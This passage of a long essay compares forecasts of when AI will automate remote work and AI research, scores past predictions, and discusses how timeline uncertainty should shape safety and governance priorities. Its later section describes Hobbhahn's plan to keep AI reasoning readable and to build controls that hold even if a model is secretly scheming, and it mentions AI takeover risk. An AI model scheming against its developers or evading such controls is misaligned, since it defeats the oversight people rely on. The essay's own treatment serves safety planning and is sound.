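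A 50% success rate is a weak standard for a worker, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. AI may now be much better at tidy work than at messy work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on some software tasks that are easy to check with few resources and don't need many new ideas. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, doesn't expect time horizons that long on other work.

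### Tests of paid remote work

Two tests come closer to Erdil's milestone, and they gave very different results within weeks of each other.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, design and data analysis. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. Each AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

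OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals wrote its tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a person's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human work in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

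| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | a whole freelance project | one well-specified task |
| Typical length for a person | about 29 hours | about 7 hours |
| What counts as success | a client would accept it | at least as good as a professional's |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | just under 50% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample paid work, but GDPval provides the context and asks for one document or file at a time, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects combine several kinds of files and need visual judgment. Full automation of remote work requires completing whole projects, as well as parts of a job that neither test includes, such as finding out what the client really wants. The Remote Labor Index is therefore the better measure of how far AI is from automating remote work, and it favors Erdil's forecast more than GDPval does.

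AI may already be able to complete a much larger share of remote freelance projects than the published figures show. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) reported in April that AI was still failing more than 95% of them, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came out later. The same article describes METR's evidence that models can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years, a view the MIT researchers say their own work overturns. If METR is right, a success rate below 5% doesn't mean that full automation is decades away.

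80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes messier tests, including simulated vending machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These tests show how agents fail, but each is a single case and hard to turn into a trend. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests that people list the tasks they regularly do at work and periodically check how well AI does them, and it starts with its author's own job. If many workers did this, the results would be more useful evidence about remote work than another programming test, although people might harshly judge an AI that could replace them.

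### How the short timelines have done

In 2023, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was four years, or November 2027. The forecast hasn't failed yet, but if AI still fails most freelance projects, it would have to improve extremely quickly to reach that level by then.

His six-step scenario can be scored now, though he later explained that it was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his actual median.

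| Due | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard | Anthropic released a test version in October 2024 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | A general-purpose agent becomes as big a sensation as ChatGPT | Agents spread in 2025, mainly among programmers |
| Early 2025 | AI plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | Claude was stuck in a Pokémon cave; clear progress came in 2026 |
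| Third quarter of 2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | Partly true in 2026, when technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Early 2026 | AI does nearly all AI research | By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligence | Did not happen |

The early steps came six months to a year late, and the last two haven't happened. Kokotajlo would have added a year to the scenario, so the early steps were close to his real expectations. A commenter who was evidently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged in early 2025 that the scenario was too optimistic about 2024, "but not by a huge amount". He thought Erdil's median world was further off in the other direction. Extrapolating from OpenAI's tripling revenue, he expected it to reach about $30 billion in 2026, three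 years after the dialogue instead of ten. OpenAI now expects $35 billion for that year.

Kokotajlo's other predictions have been more accurate. In 2021 he wrote of early 2026, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", which was about right for programmers. In early 2025 he predicted that by the end of that year AI would probably be able to write machine-learning papers on its own, though they would be buggy and mostly unimportant. The results that the NeurIPS authors rejected in July 2026 fit that description. He did not expect AI to do such research reliably until the end of 2027.

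*AI 2027* must be scored with similar care. Lifland told Filan that its dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. They deliberately included details they considered improbable, because a story in which nothing unlikely happens is unrealistic, so it is fairer to score the scenario's pace than its plot. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as forecast. The scenario has AI nearly automating coding in early 2027, about two years after publication. At 65% of the forecast speed, this would take about three years and happen in the spring of 2028.

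Other short timelines have failed. Erdil and Besiroglu recalled in 2025 that Amodei had told Patel two years earlier to expect AGI in two or perhaps three years. Both deadlines have now passed. Besiroglu also remembered a researcher, later a senior figure at Anthropic, advising people in 2017 not to start a PhD because AI would automate everyone's work before they finished.

### How much the scores should count

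One question in the dialogue, whether AGI will arrive by 2027, can be scored by the same rule for everyone. Kokotajlo started with a probability of 50% and Erdil with 6%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the result favors Erdil by 1.9 to 1, because he gave that outcome 94% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the result favors Kokotajlo by 8.3 to 1.

Another year without AGI should therefore do little to settle their disagreement. The revenue and olympiad results are better evidence of the speed of progress so far, where Erdil was wrong by a factor of three and Kokotajlo by a factor of less than two. Erdil has so far been closer on whether AI can do complete jobs.

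### What the long-timeline forecasters have said since

Erdil's latest dated forecast is the median of about 20 years he gave in April 2025. He, Besiroglu and Barnett don't seem to have published new dates since mid-2025, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have issued any as an institute.

In *The future of AI is already written*, an October 2025 essay for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation is inevitable because AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only helps them. They don't say when full automation will happen. They also claim that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do. By their estimate, the compute for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

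If full automation followed the same pattern, it would come within a few years of sufficient compute becoming available. That is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance Erdil gave in 2023 that the compute framework was missing something important. But the examples are all inventions that people eventually made, so they can't show how often a technology remains uninvented long after its known requirements are met.

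In March 2025, Barnett also suggested that if new evidence always shortens Erdil's timeline, Erdil should make the whole change at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his estimate often enough to reveal a bias. A month later he shortened it again. Under a simple curve fitted to his 2023 odds, 17 months without AGI should have moved his median from 2063 to about 2066. It moved to 2045 instead, so he must have found the news of those months very surprising.

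Forecasters with shorter timelines have changed direction more often. FutureSearch compared researchers who had published at least two forecasts. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and others then lengthened theirs during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

### Current dates from other forecasters

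AI Futures Project reported in its first-quarter update that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident after improving their model. Redwood Research's article gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%.

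Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, ask about broader milestones.

| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | early 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | first general AI system, which also has to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
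| Erdil | April 2025 | full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| Institute's superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to Erdil's milestone and in some ways harder. The experts' median date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but they gave about an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Including the other 20% would push the median past 2050, because the overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of their forecast for this century (50% ÷ 80%).

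Erdil's date for full automation is late by the standards of AI researchers but earlier than the expert panel's. The panel's forecast may be too late, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Erdil admitted to the same mistake in 2025.

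## Finding where long and short forecasts part

We can find the source of a disagreement between two forecasters by first checking that they are forecasting the same event, then swapping their assumptions one at a time to see how far each swap moves the date, and finally asking both what evidence would change their minds. Erdil has defended his dates in three long recorded conversations, which contain enough detail to try this.

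### Debates and interviews

In November 2023, Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo debated in writing for three hours, with questions from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Their median forecasts ranged from 4 to 40 years. In March 2025, Erdil debated Barnett, a colleague who shared many of his assumptions. Erdil said their timelines differed by a factor of about three, and Barnett thought his own differed from Amodei's by about as much.

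In the April 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu were on the same side, and Patel raised objections, some of which came from Kokotajlo. Patel had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who both helped write *AI 2027*. He wrote that he came in skeptical and learned a lot by trying his objections on them. Neither pair was there to answer the other, so an argument that went unanswered in one episode may still have a good answer.

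Some copies of the 2023 dialogue leave out the speakers' names, but the context shows who gave which probabilities in its closing exercise. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario and answered first. The list that starts at 6% is Erdil's, since another participant then asks him by name why he reached 95% at the fifth step. The list that starts at 20% is Cotra's. A later comment confirms these attributions by giving all three people's figures for the fourth step.

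### Forecasting the same event

In 2023, all three debaters forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, so their 36-year spread is a real disagreement. But the choice of event affects Erdil's forecast much more than Kokotajlo's. In the comments under the dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, Kokotajlo separated four events: AI can do 99% of remote tasks, AI can overpower humanity, AI can do 99% of all tasks, and AI has actually taken those tasks over. He expected the first three to happen in that order within a year, possibly within a month, and only the fourth to take longer. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to come into wide use.

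A scenario also differs from a forecast. In August 2026, Lifland told Filan that *AI 2027* was meant to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vaguer claims would have been more likely to come true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each was unlikely. So a reader who finds one month of the scenario unbelievable doesn't necessarily disagree with Lifland.

### Exchanging one assumption

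Erdil told Cotra and colleagues that he would end up agreeing with Cotra if he were sure that compute-based models were right. His median would then fall from 40 years to about 13, so this one assumption accounts for about 27 of the 36 years between his median and Kokotajlo's. Measured as a ratio, it accounts for only about half the gap, because it would cut Erdil's median by a factor of three, and Kokotajlo's is another factor of three below Cotra's.

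The rest of the gap comes mainly from different estimates of the compute threshold. Kokotajlo's distribution was centered a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He doubted that it would take as much as four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4 to produce a system that could do an OpenAI engineer's job remotely at ten times human speed. Cotra thought four orders sounded roughly right. That would be about 2×10^29 FLOP, which Epoch later thought a training run could reach by 2030. Erdil didn't expect even 10^30 FLOP to be enough to replace people at most tasks.

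Small differences in the threshold have a large effect on dates because compute was growing unusually fast. In 2023, developers could still scale up just by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected this to last three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs by then. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI could do this before the easy scaling ended.

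Cotra noted that the difference between giving a scenario like Kokotajlo's a 25% chance and giving it 50% is about one bit of evidence, which is easy to find and hard to argue about. The odds differ by a factor of three, which is slightly more than one bit. She also gave a 15% chance to a world that developed as slowly as Erdil's median or slower, so she found both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's worlds plausible.

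Erdil and Barnett's disagreement is harder to explain. They agree that ordinary practical skills matter more to the economy than brilliance and that AI is slower to acquire them, so neither point can explain a threefold difference in their timelines. Barnett even offered evidence for Erdil's side. When he tried to get Operator, an OpenAI agent, to do routine computer work, it kept getting stuck in loops or failing to find the button for the next page. He suggested that they had started from different guesses and updated in the same way. Before looking into AI, Erdil might have said it would take 200 years to reach growth of 30%, while Barnett expected it around something like the late 21st century. If Barnett is right, new evidence will bring their forecasts together only slowly.

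### Whether delays multiply a forecast

Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable didn't allow enough for such delays. Kokotajlo wanted to add about three years for unexpected delays. Erdil, apparently, replied that the adjustment should multiply the forecast unless there is a strong reason to add a fixed amount.

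Kokotajlo argued in his defense that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a trend. Nobody extrapolating the fall in solar prices, for example, halves the slope to be safe. He also said he had already doubled his own estimate from two years to four, giving 2027 even though he could easily picture AI of this kind in 2025.

This dispute can't explain much of the gap. Adding three years to a four-year forecast gives seven, and doubling it gives eight. Delays would have to multiply the forecast by ten to turn four years into forty.

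An older forecast suggests that extending a trend is less safe than Kokotajlo thought. Cotra praised the roboticist Hans Moravec for expecting AI to become capable when computers had enough power. Erdil, who knew the prediction only secondhand, recalled that in 1988 Moravec had expected machines to match the brain by about 2010. If they do so in 2037, what he expected to take 22 years will have taken 49. Such a forecast can be late even if the hardware trend holds, because the forecaster can misjudge how much computing power the job takes.

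Kokotajlo's six-step scenario also provides some evidence. In 2026, a commenter (apparently Erdil) on the dialogue by Cotra and colleagues gave the steps new dates and found that these fit well if every interval in the scenario is multiplied by 1.7. The table counts months from November 2023 to the middle of each quarter.

| Step | Scenario | Commenter's date | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
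| 2, a popular general-purpose agent | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 2.0 |
| 3, a better model that plays some games at first try | 15 months | 24 months | 9 months | 1.6 |
| 4, AI as a coworker for millions | 21 months | 36 months (expected) | 15 months | 1.7 |

The second and third steps came equally late, which fits a fixed delay at least as well as a multiplied one. The fifth step, when AI does essentially all AI research, is a better test because adding nine months puts it in November 2026, while multiplying by 1.7 puts it in September 2027. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, so multiplying looks more accurate.

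The participants also disagreed about how much people would deliberately slow AI down. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay it by no more than a year, though he hoped for a longer delay. Cotra expected regulation and caution about public relations to slow AI, as they do any important technology. Erdil worried less about particular obstacles than about ones he hadn't thought of.

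### How far to distrust extreme conclusions

The 2023 participants also forecast when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as today. Erdil was generally skeptical of arguments for conclusions this wild, because someone can usually make a convincing case for the opposite too. He compared this to how a gambler partly defers to the market's odds because their own model may be wrong. Kokotajlo thought such skepticism was a poor guide compared with building and debating models.

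A commenter doubted that world energy use could grow 1,000-fold in 10 to 20 years, giving this a probability below 0.1%. Energy use had grown about tenfold in a century, and its fastest doubling took 18 years. A 1,000-fold increase is ten doublings, which would require one every year or two. The reply, evidently from Kokotajlo, was that past industrial growth is a poor guide to an economy designed by a million superintelligent systems.

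Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the economy to double every year or two once AI has automated most work, so Erdil can't easily reject the conclusion itself. But he doubts that this growth will start soon.

Kokotajlo also argued that if your best guess is X years, more uncertainty should make both 2X and X/2 more likely. If it raises both equally, the median doesn't move. Erdil's median moves a lot because his uncertainty mostly adds weight to long timelines. He assumes a long wait if the compute framework is wrong.

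Another commenter, with experience in civil engineering, replied that unknown factors on such projects nearly always cause delays. With computer chips and solar panels, surprises have been about as likely to speed progress as to slow it. AI research looks more like chip development than bridge building, but putting AI to work in thousands of kinds of firms may not. Kokotajlo's point is therefore stronger for forecasts of what AI can do than for forecasts of when employers will use it.

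### Minor additions or whole abilities

In 2023 the participants largely agreed about what current models did badly, but disagreed about whether fixing it would take tinkering or something new. Cotra said models were weak at in-context learning, the ability to pick up new skills from the material in front of them, and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems, for instance by having a model write down lessons and look them up later, but that this would take extra scale and time. Kokotajlo thought AI agents didn't have to avoid mistakes as long as they noticed and recovered from them.

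Erdil was more struck by bizarre failures. He had read that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, although a full solution might well be in its training data. Another participant thought the game might just be hard to represent as text. Readers who tested GPT-4 found that it followed the rules but missed winning moves, and one tried for an hour to get it to play well and failed. Erdil expected similar gaps to keep appearing when employers tried to replace people with AI.

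One reader proposed testing models on a software project that would take a skilled person a week. He thought models lacked the long-term memory and exploratory way of working that the project required, and that add-ons would be too rigid to supply them. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would need progress on both. He expected that progress within three years, and said he would admit to being totally wrong about something if it hadn't come within four. By 2026, Epoch believed Claude Opus 4.6 had finished a programming job that would take an engineer weeks. Kokotajlo was right about programming, but that doesn't settle whether the same add-ons are enough for work that can't be checked automatically.

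### Learning carried from one field to another

People can run companies with brains that evolved on the savannah. The participants called this "savannah-to-boardroom" transfer, and neither Erdil nor Cotra expected AI to come close to it within a few years. Erdil thought weak transfer was one of the main reasons AI would not greatly speed up the economy or its own development. Cotra thought AI could automate AI research without such transfer, because developers would train models on exactly that work. She compared such a model to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct and would be no good at most other things.

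Evidence of strong transfer would therefore shorten Erdil's timeline, but a lack of strong transfer wouldn't lengthen Kokotajlo's, because he doesn't think AI research needs it. A test of his view is whether AI can take over research while still learning unfamiliar skills badly. If it can, he and Cotra are right that the speed of AI research doesn't depend on transfer, even if Erdil is right that AI lacks it.

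It's also unclear what would count as transfer. One reader noted that researchers designed the architecture of language models for translation, and it then worked on images. He thought a better test would be how well a model learns a new field from one textbook.

### Brilliant researchers or ordinary workers

Erdil and Barnett think most of the value of AI will come from ordinary work, so they find Amodei's description of future AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center" misleading. Biological researchers, for example, earn a very small share of all wages. Defenders of Amodei's description answer that research is worth far more to society than researchers are paid. Erdil finds this implausible, and Barnett adds that even if it were true, an AI company couldn't collect most of that value, so it would have little reason to use its chips for biology. Erdil also thinks science has hundreds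 of bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone would not produce a flood of new technologies.

Their preference for ordinary work rests partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Erdil's rule is that skills in which people differ little will be harder for AI to match. In his chess example, going from a club player's rating of 1200 to a world champion's 2800 took a roughly 100,000-fold gain in computing power and software. By contrast, nearly everyone can use a fork or assemble IKEA furniture, which Barnett suggests as a test for AI. Erdil admits that his rule has exceptions, an obvious one being language, since nearly everyone speaks fluently and AI learned to converse before it could win olympiad medals.

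The argument about ordinary work is convincing for most science, but not for AI research, which matters most to short timelines. A company that speeds up its own AI research keeps much of the benefit, so Barnett's point about revenue doesn't apply. In 2023 Kokotajlo, then on a team at OpenAI, guessed that remote AI engineers working at ten times human speed would make algorithmic progress there about ten times as fast. Cotra expected the same speedup, but only after the first such systems had spent some time improving themselves and the way people worked with them.

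### AI that is faster and smarter than people

Critics of Erdil's April 2025 essay object that it leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than people. In his brain count, each AI worker replaces one person. Kokotajlo instead expects AI engineers that work 5 to 100 times as fast as people, and he thinks AI companies would pay almost any price for them.

Erdil has answered the point about speed in comments on LessWrong, arguing that a processor's clock speed doesn't show how fast an AI thinks. Some people conclude that AI will think ten million times as fast as people because a processor runs a billion cycles a second and a neuron only a hundred or so. Erdil replies that by this reasoning a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A language model writes perhaps 20 words a second and a fast typist one, so the model is about 20 times as fast, whereas computers multiply numbers at least ten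 billion times as fast as people. Developers can make a model faster by making it smaller, but its work gets worse. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only if they had far more time to think.

He does accept that for any given task some AI system will probably be 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, if it can use enough computing power. That need not change his brain count, because one AI worker at ten times human speed does as much as ten at normal speed and should need about as much hardware as all ten. Speed helps further only when each step has to wait for the one before, as in a long research project.

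Erdil has a weaker answer to the point about intelligence. No number of average chess players could beat a world champion by working in parallel, and by his own figures the difference between them is equivalent to five orders of magnitude of computing. If AI came to exceed the best researchers by a similar margin, counting it as a number of average workers would badly understate its ability. His best reply is that research also needs experiments, which don't get faster just because the researcher is brilliant.

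### What each would have to see

The table gives each participant's chance of AGI by 2027 if Kokotajlo's six-step scenario had come true up to that step.

| Scenario true up to | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Step 1, a model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Step 2, a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Step 3, a better model that plays some games at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
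| Step 4, AI as a coworker for millions | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Step 5, AI doing essentially all AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Step 6, superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's estimate rises fairly evenly, while almost three quarters of Erdil's increase from 6% to 95% comes at the fifth step, which he took to mean an AI that could run the whole company. Cotra could imagine an AI that automates research but still can't do other jobs. If Erdil's reading of the step is right, the evidence that would change his mind will arrive at about the same time as AGI, too late to be a useful warning.

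The exercise also shows that saying in advance how they would update does little to bind people. In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth step. Another commenter replied that all three participants' actual probabilities were probably lower than the ones they had given for that step. Erdil evidently agreed about his own, since he did not think there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AI within a few years. He concluded that he must have pictured something more impressive in 2023. By his estimate, progress had been faster than in 75 to 80% of the futures he expected then, but it would have had to be faster than in more than 90% of them to raise his probability to 30%. He had warned during the dialogue that the steps were too vague to score.

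Over dinner after the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a sharper test. Kokotajlo had ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program. By his account, he thought AI assistants could probably build and run most of them within four years, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. They agreed that if it happened within four years, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's position, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's.

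This is a much better test than the scenario because one of them has to change his mind by a fixed date. In the July 2026 test on two NeurIPS papers, agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results, but Kokotajlo had kept design and interpretation for himself, so he seems to have been right with more than a year to spare.

The table lists the main cruxes, meaning the beliefs that would change a forecast if the forecaster gave them up.

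| Crux | Longer timelines | Shorter timelines | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is enough compute sufficient? | Erdil: perhaps, 50% in 2023 | Cotra and Kokotajlo: very likely | Whether models trained with 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP still have the weaknesses of today's |
| Do delays multiply? | Yes | No, add about three years | Whether later steps of a dated scenario slip by more than earlier ones |
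| Should extreme conclusions count against an argument? | Yes, especially when the date is near | No, test the model behind them | Whether world growth passes 5% a year before the mid-2030s |
| What do models lack? | Whole abilities, such as carrying out long plans | Reliability and memory, which tinkering can supply | Whether AI can run a months-long office project without rescue |
| Does AI need to transfer learning between fields? | Yes, for any large effect | Not for AI research | Whether AI takes over research while still learning unfamiliar skills badly |
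| Which AI workers matter most? | Millions of ordinary ones | A few very good AI researchers | Whether algorithms improve several times faster while other jobs hardly change |
| Do speed and intelligence change the count of workers? | Little, since both cost compute | A great deal | Whether AI finishes in days research that takes the best teams months, experiments included |
| Which trend should forecasters extend? | Revenue | Time horizons and research automation | Which one keeps its pace if the other slows |

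## Using a broad forecast to set safety and governance priorities

Erdil's median forecast for full labor automation is 2045, but he also gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. Waiting until the 2040s to act would ignore that chance. Toby Ord, who researches AI governance at Oxford, describes this mistake in *Broad timelines* (2026). He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts also find that credible.

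Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

The deadline for safety work may also come before full automation of remote work. Ord wants to know how long people have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He therefore forecasts the point at which AI would be doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and his median is 2038. When a commenter asked for something easier to measure, Ord answered that a date for automating remote jobs would require a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline. If AI can do AI research before it can do every remote job, someone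 who accepts Erdil's dates should put more than 30% on the deadline falling before 2035.

### Hobbhahn's plan and Ord's portfolio

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, plans for the early end of the forecast range. He argues that even people whose median forecasts are later should see a more than 10% chance of AI replacing a top AI researcher around 2027, and that this is enough to require a plan. He imagines an AI company that is sure it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow his advice, but won't accept more than three months of delay. He assumes that there will be no scientific breakthroughs in safety or major treaties, and that no company will be willing to stop racing.

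Under those conditions, he wants developers, at a minimum, to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wants them to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research isn't successfully scheming, or secretly working against them. Most of his plan follows from this second requirement. Developers would keep the model's written reasoning readable and honest, monitor it closely, and build controls that would work even if the model were scheming. He gives basic research a lower priority because it might not produce results in time.

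Ord agrees that early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would suggest, since the world is least prepared for it, and he thinks governments give it far too little weight. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival when they think they are only hedging against it. He once thought it was too late to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to early arrival, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternatives.

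His example of such a project is Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organization he co-founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He picked this success in hindsight, and most new organizations don't grow like that. His more modest estimate is easier to accept. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

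One commenter on Ord's essay, who gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, thinks most people should still focus on AI arriving early. They argue that it is easier to aim work at a world much like today's, and that such work usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at the 2040s is less useful if AI comes early. Another commenter denies that the field is hedging well. They have seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment on a short timeline.

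Hobbhahn's critics mostly object to what his plan leaves out. In the comments under his post, a reader named Akash points out that it omits government, although Washington has suddenly taken an interest in security before, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. Another reader asks how a careful company would stop a careless one. DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 after nine weeks. A third objects to the claim that skipping any top-priority measure would very likely bring catastrophe. Hobbhahn concedes this and says he should have written that skipping one would create more risk than humanity should accept.

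Despite their different starting points, Hobbhahn and Ord both want developers to keep AI reasoning readable. Hobbhahn would accept twice the running cost for this in ordinary use and five times the cost in high-stakes use. Ord would immediately ban models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

### Dividing 100 people between early and late arrival

The following example is illustrative. A field of 100 people has to divide its present work between two cases, one in which AI arrives in 2031 and one in which it arrives in 2046. Assume that each doubling of the number of people working on a case improves the outcome by the same amount, so one more person matters half as much when twice as many are already at work. The best division is the one where moving a person from one case to the other gains nothing:

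P₁ × w₁ / n₁ = P₂ × w₂ / n₂

P is the probability of the case and w is how effective work on it is. The number of people working on it by the time AI arrives is n, which includes newcomers. If N₁ and N₂ newcomers have joined by 2031 and 2046, the number of today's 100 people who should prepare for early arrival is

s × (100 + N₁ + N₂) − N₁, where s = P₁w₁ / (P₁w₁ + P₂w₂)

Everyone should if the result is above 100, and nobody should if it is below zero. The effective altruism community, which many people in AI safety come from, has grown 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

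| Chance of early arrival | Yearly growth of the field | Effectiveness of late-case work (early = 1) | Newcomers by 2031 | Newcomers by 2046 | People who should prepare for early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 5% | 1 | 28 | 165 | 60 |
| 30% | 10% | 1 | 61 | 573 | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 61 | 573 | 12 |
| 30% | 10% | 2.4 | 61 | 573 | 50 |
| 30% | 10% | 5 | 61 | 573 | 0 |
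| 30% | 25% | 5 | 205 | 8,574 | 100 |

Two people with the same 2045 median could hold the forecasts in the third and fourth rows, so the median alone can't determine how to divide people between urgent work and preparation for the late case. Someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance should put everyone on urgent work, because hundreds of others will be available to prepare for the late case. But someone who gives it only a 10% chance should put almost everyone on the late case.

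A 2045 median also stops favoring urgent work if the field hardly grows or if slow projects are several times as effective. Recruiting and training are the slow projects most likely to be that effective. If a person recruited today brings in others at the same 10% a year, the field gains 6.7 people by 2046, which exceeds the fivefold advantage at which everyone should work on the late case. Growth in the field therefore makes direct work on late arrival less urgent but recruiting for it more valuable. The field can't take that growth for granted, because somebody has to train the newcomers.

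The example leaves out any benefit that work on the early case would have if AI arrives late, which would favor urgent work further. It also assumes that avoiding a takeover is equally valuable in both cases. Forethought's note instead estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, since there would be less danger of a tiny group seizing power. By that estimate, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case instead only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.5 points.

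Forethought reaches different conclusions for different people. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival, while donors should focus on arrival around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favors focusing on 2045. These estimates are fragile, and Forethought says it might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

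### What twenty years would change

| Kind of work | If AI arrives around 2030 | If AI arrives in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Mostly unfinished | Time to find new methods and test them |
| Training people | Students have barely started | Former students run the field |
| Institutions and treaties | Only quick or partial agreements | Time to negotiate and to build trust in inspections |
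| Law | First versions, hardly tested | Courts and legislatures have found and fixed faults |
| Labor policy | Emergency income support | Gradual changes to training, taxes and ownership |
| Emergency measures | Most valuable | Need repeated renewal |
| Work tied to present models | Directly useful | Largely out of date |
| Rapid career moves | Worth the lost training | Often a costly mistake |

Treaties show why time matters, because working out how to verify them can take time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to destroy bombers in a way that each could check. As Ord tells it, someone eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see. He thinks many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about the problem.

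More time helps labor policy partly because savings can accumulate. Erdil told Patel that he expects wages to rise at first, because AI will make people's remaining tasks more valuable, and eventually to fall as AI competes for all work. He thinks people will by then own enough capital to be much better off, but many people own very little. If a government put 1% of today's national output into a public investment fund every year and earned 5%, the fund would hold about 5.5% of today's output after five years and 33% after twenty. It could pay a modest dividend after twenty years, but after five it would be nearly useless as a replacement for wages.

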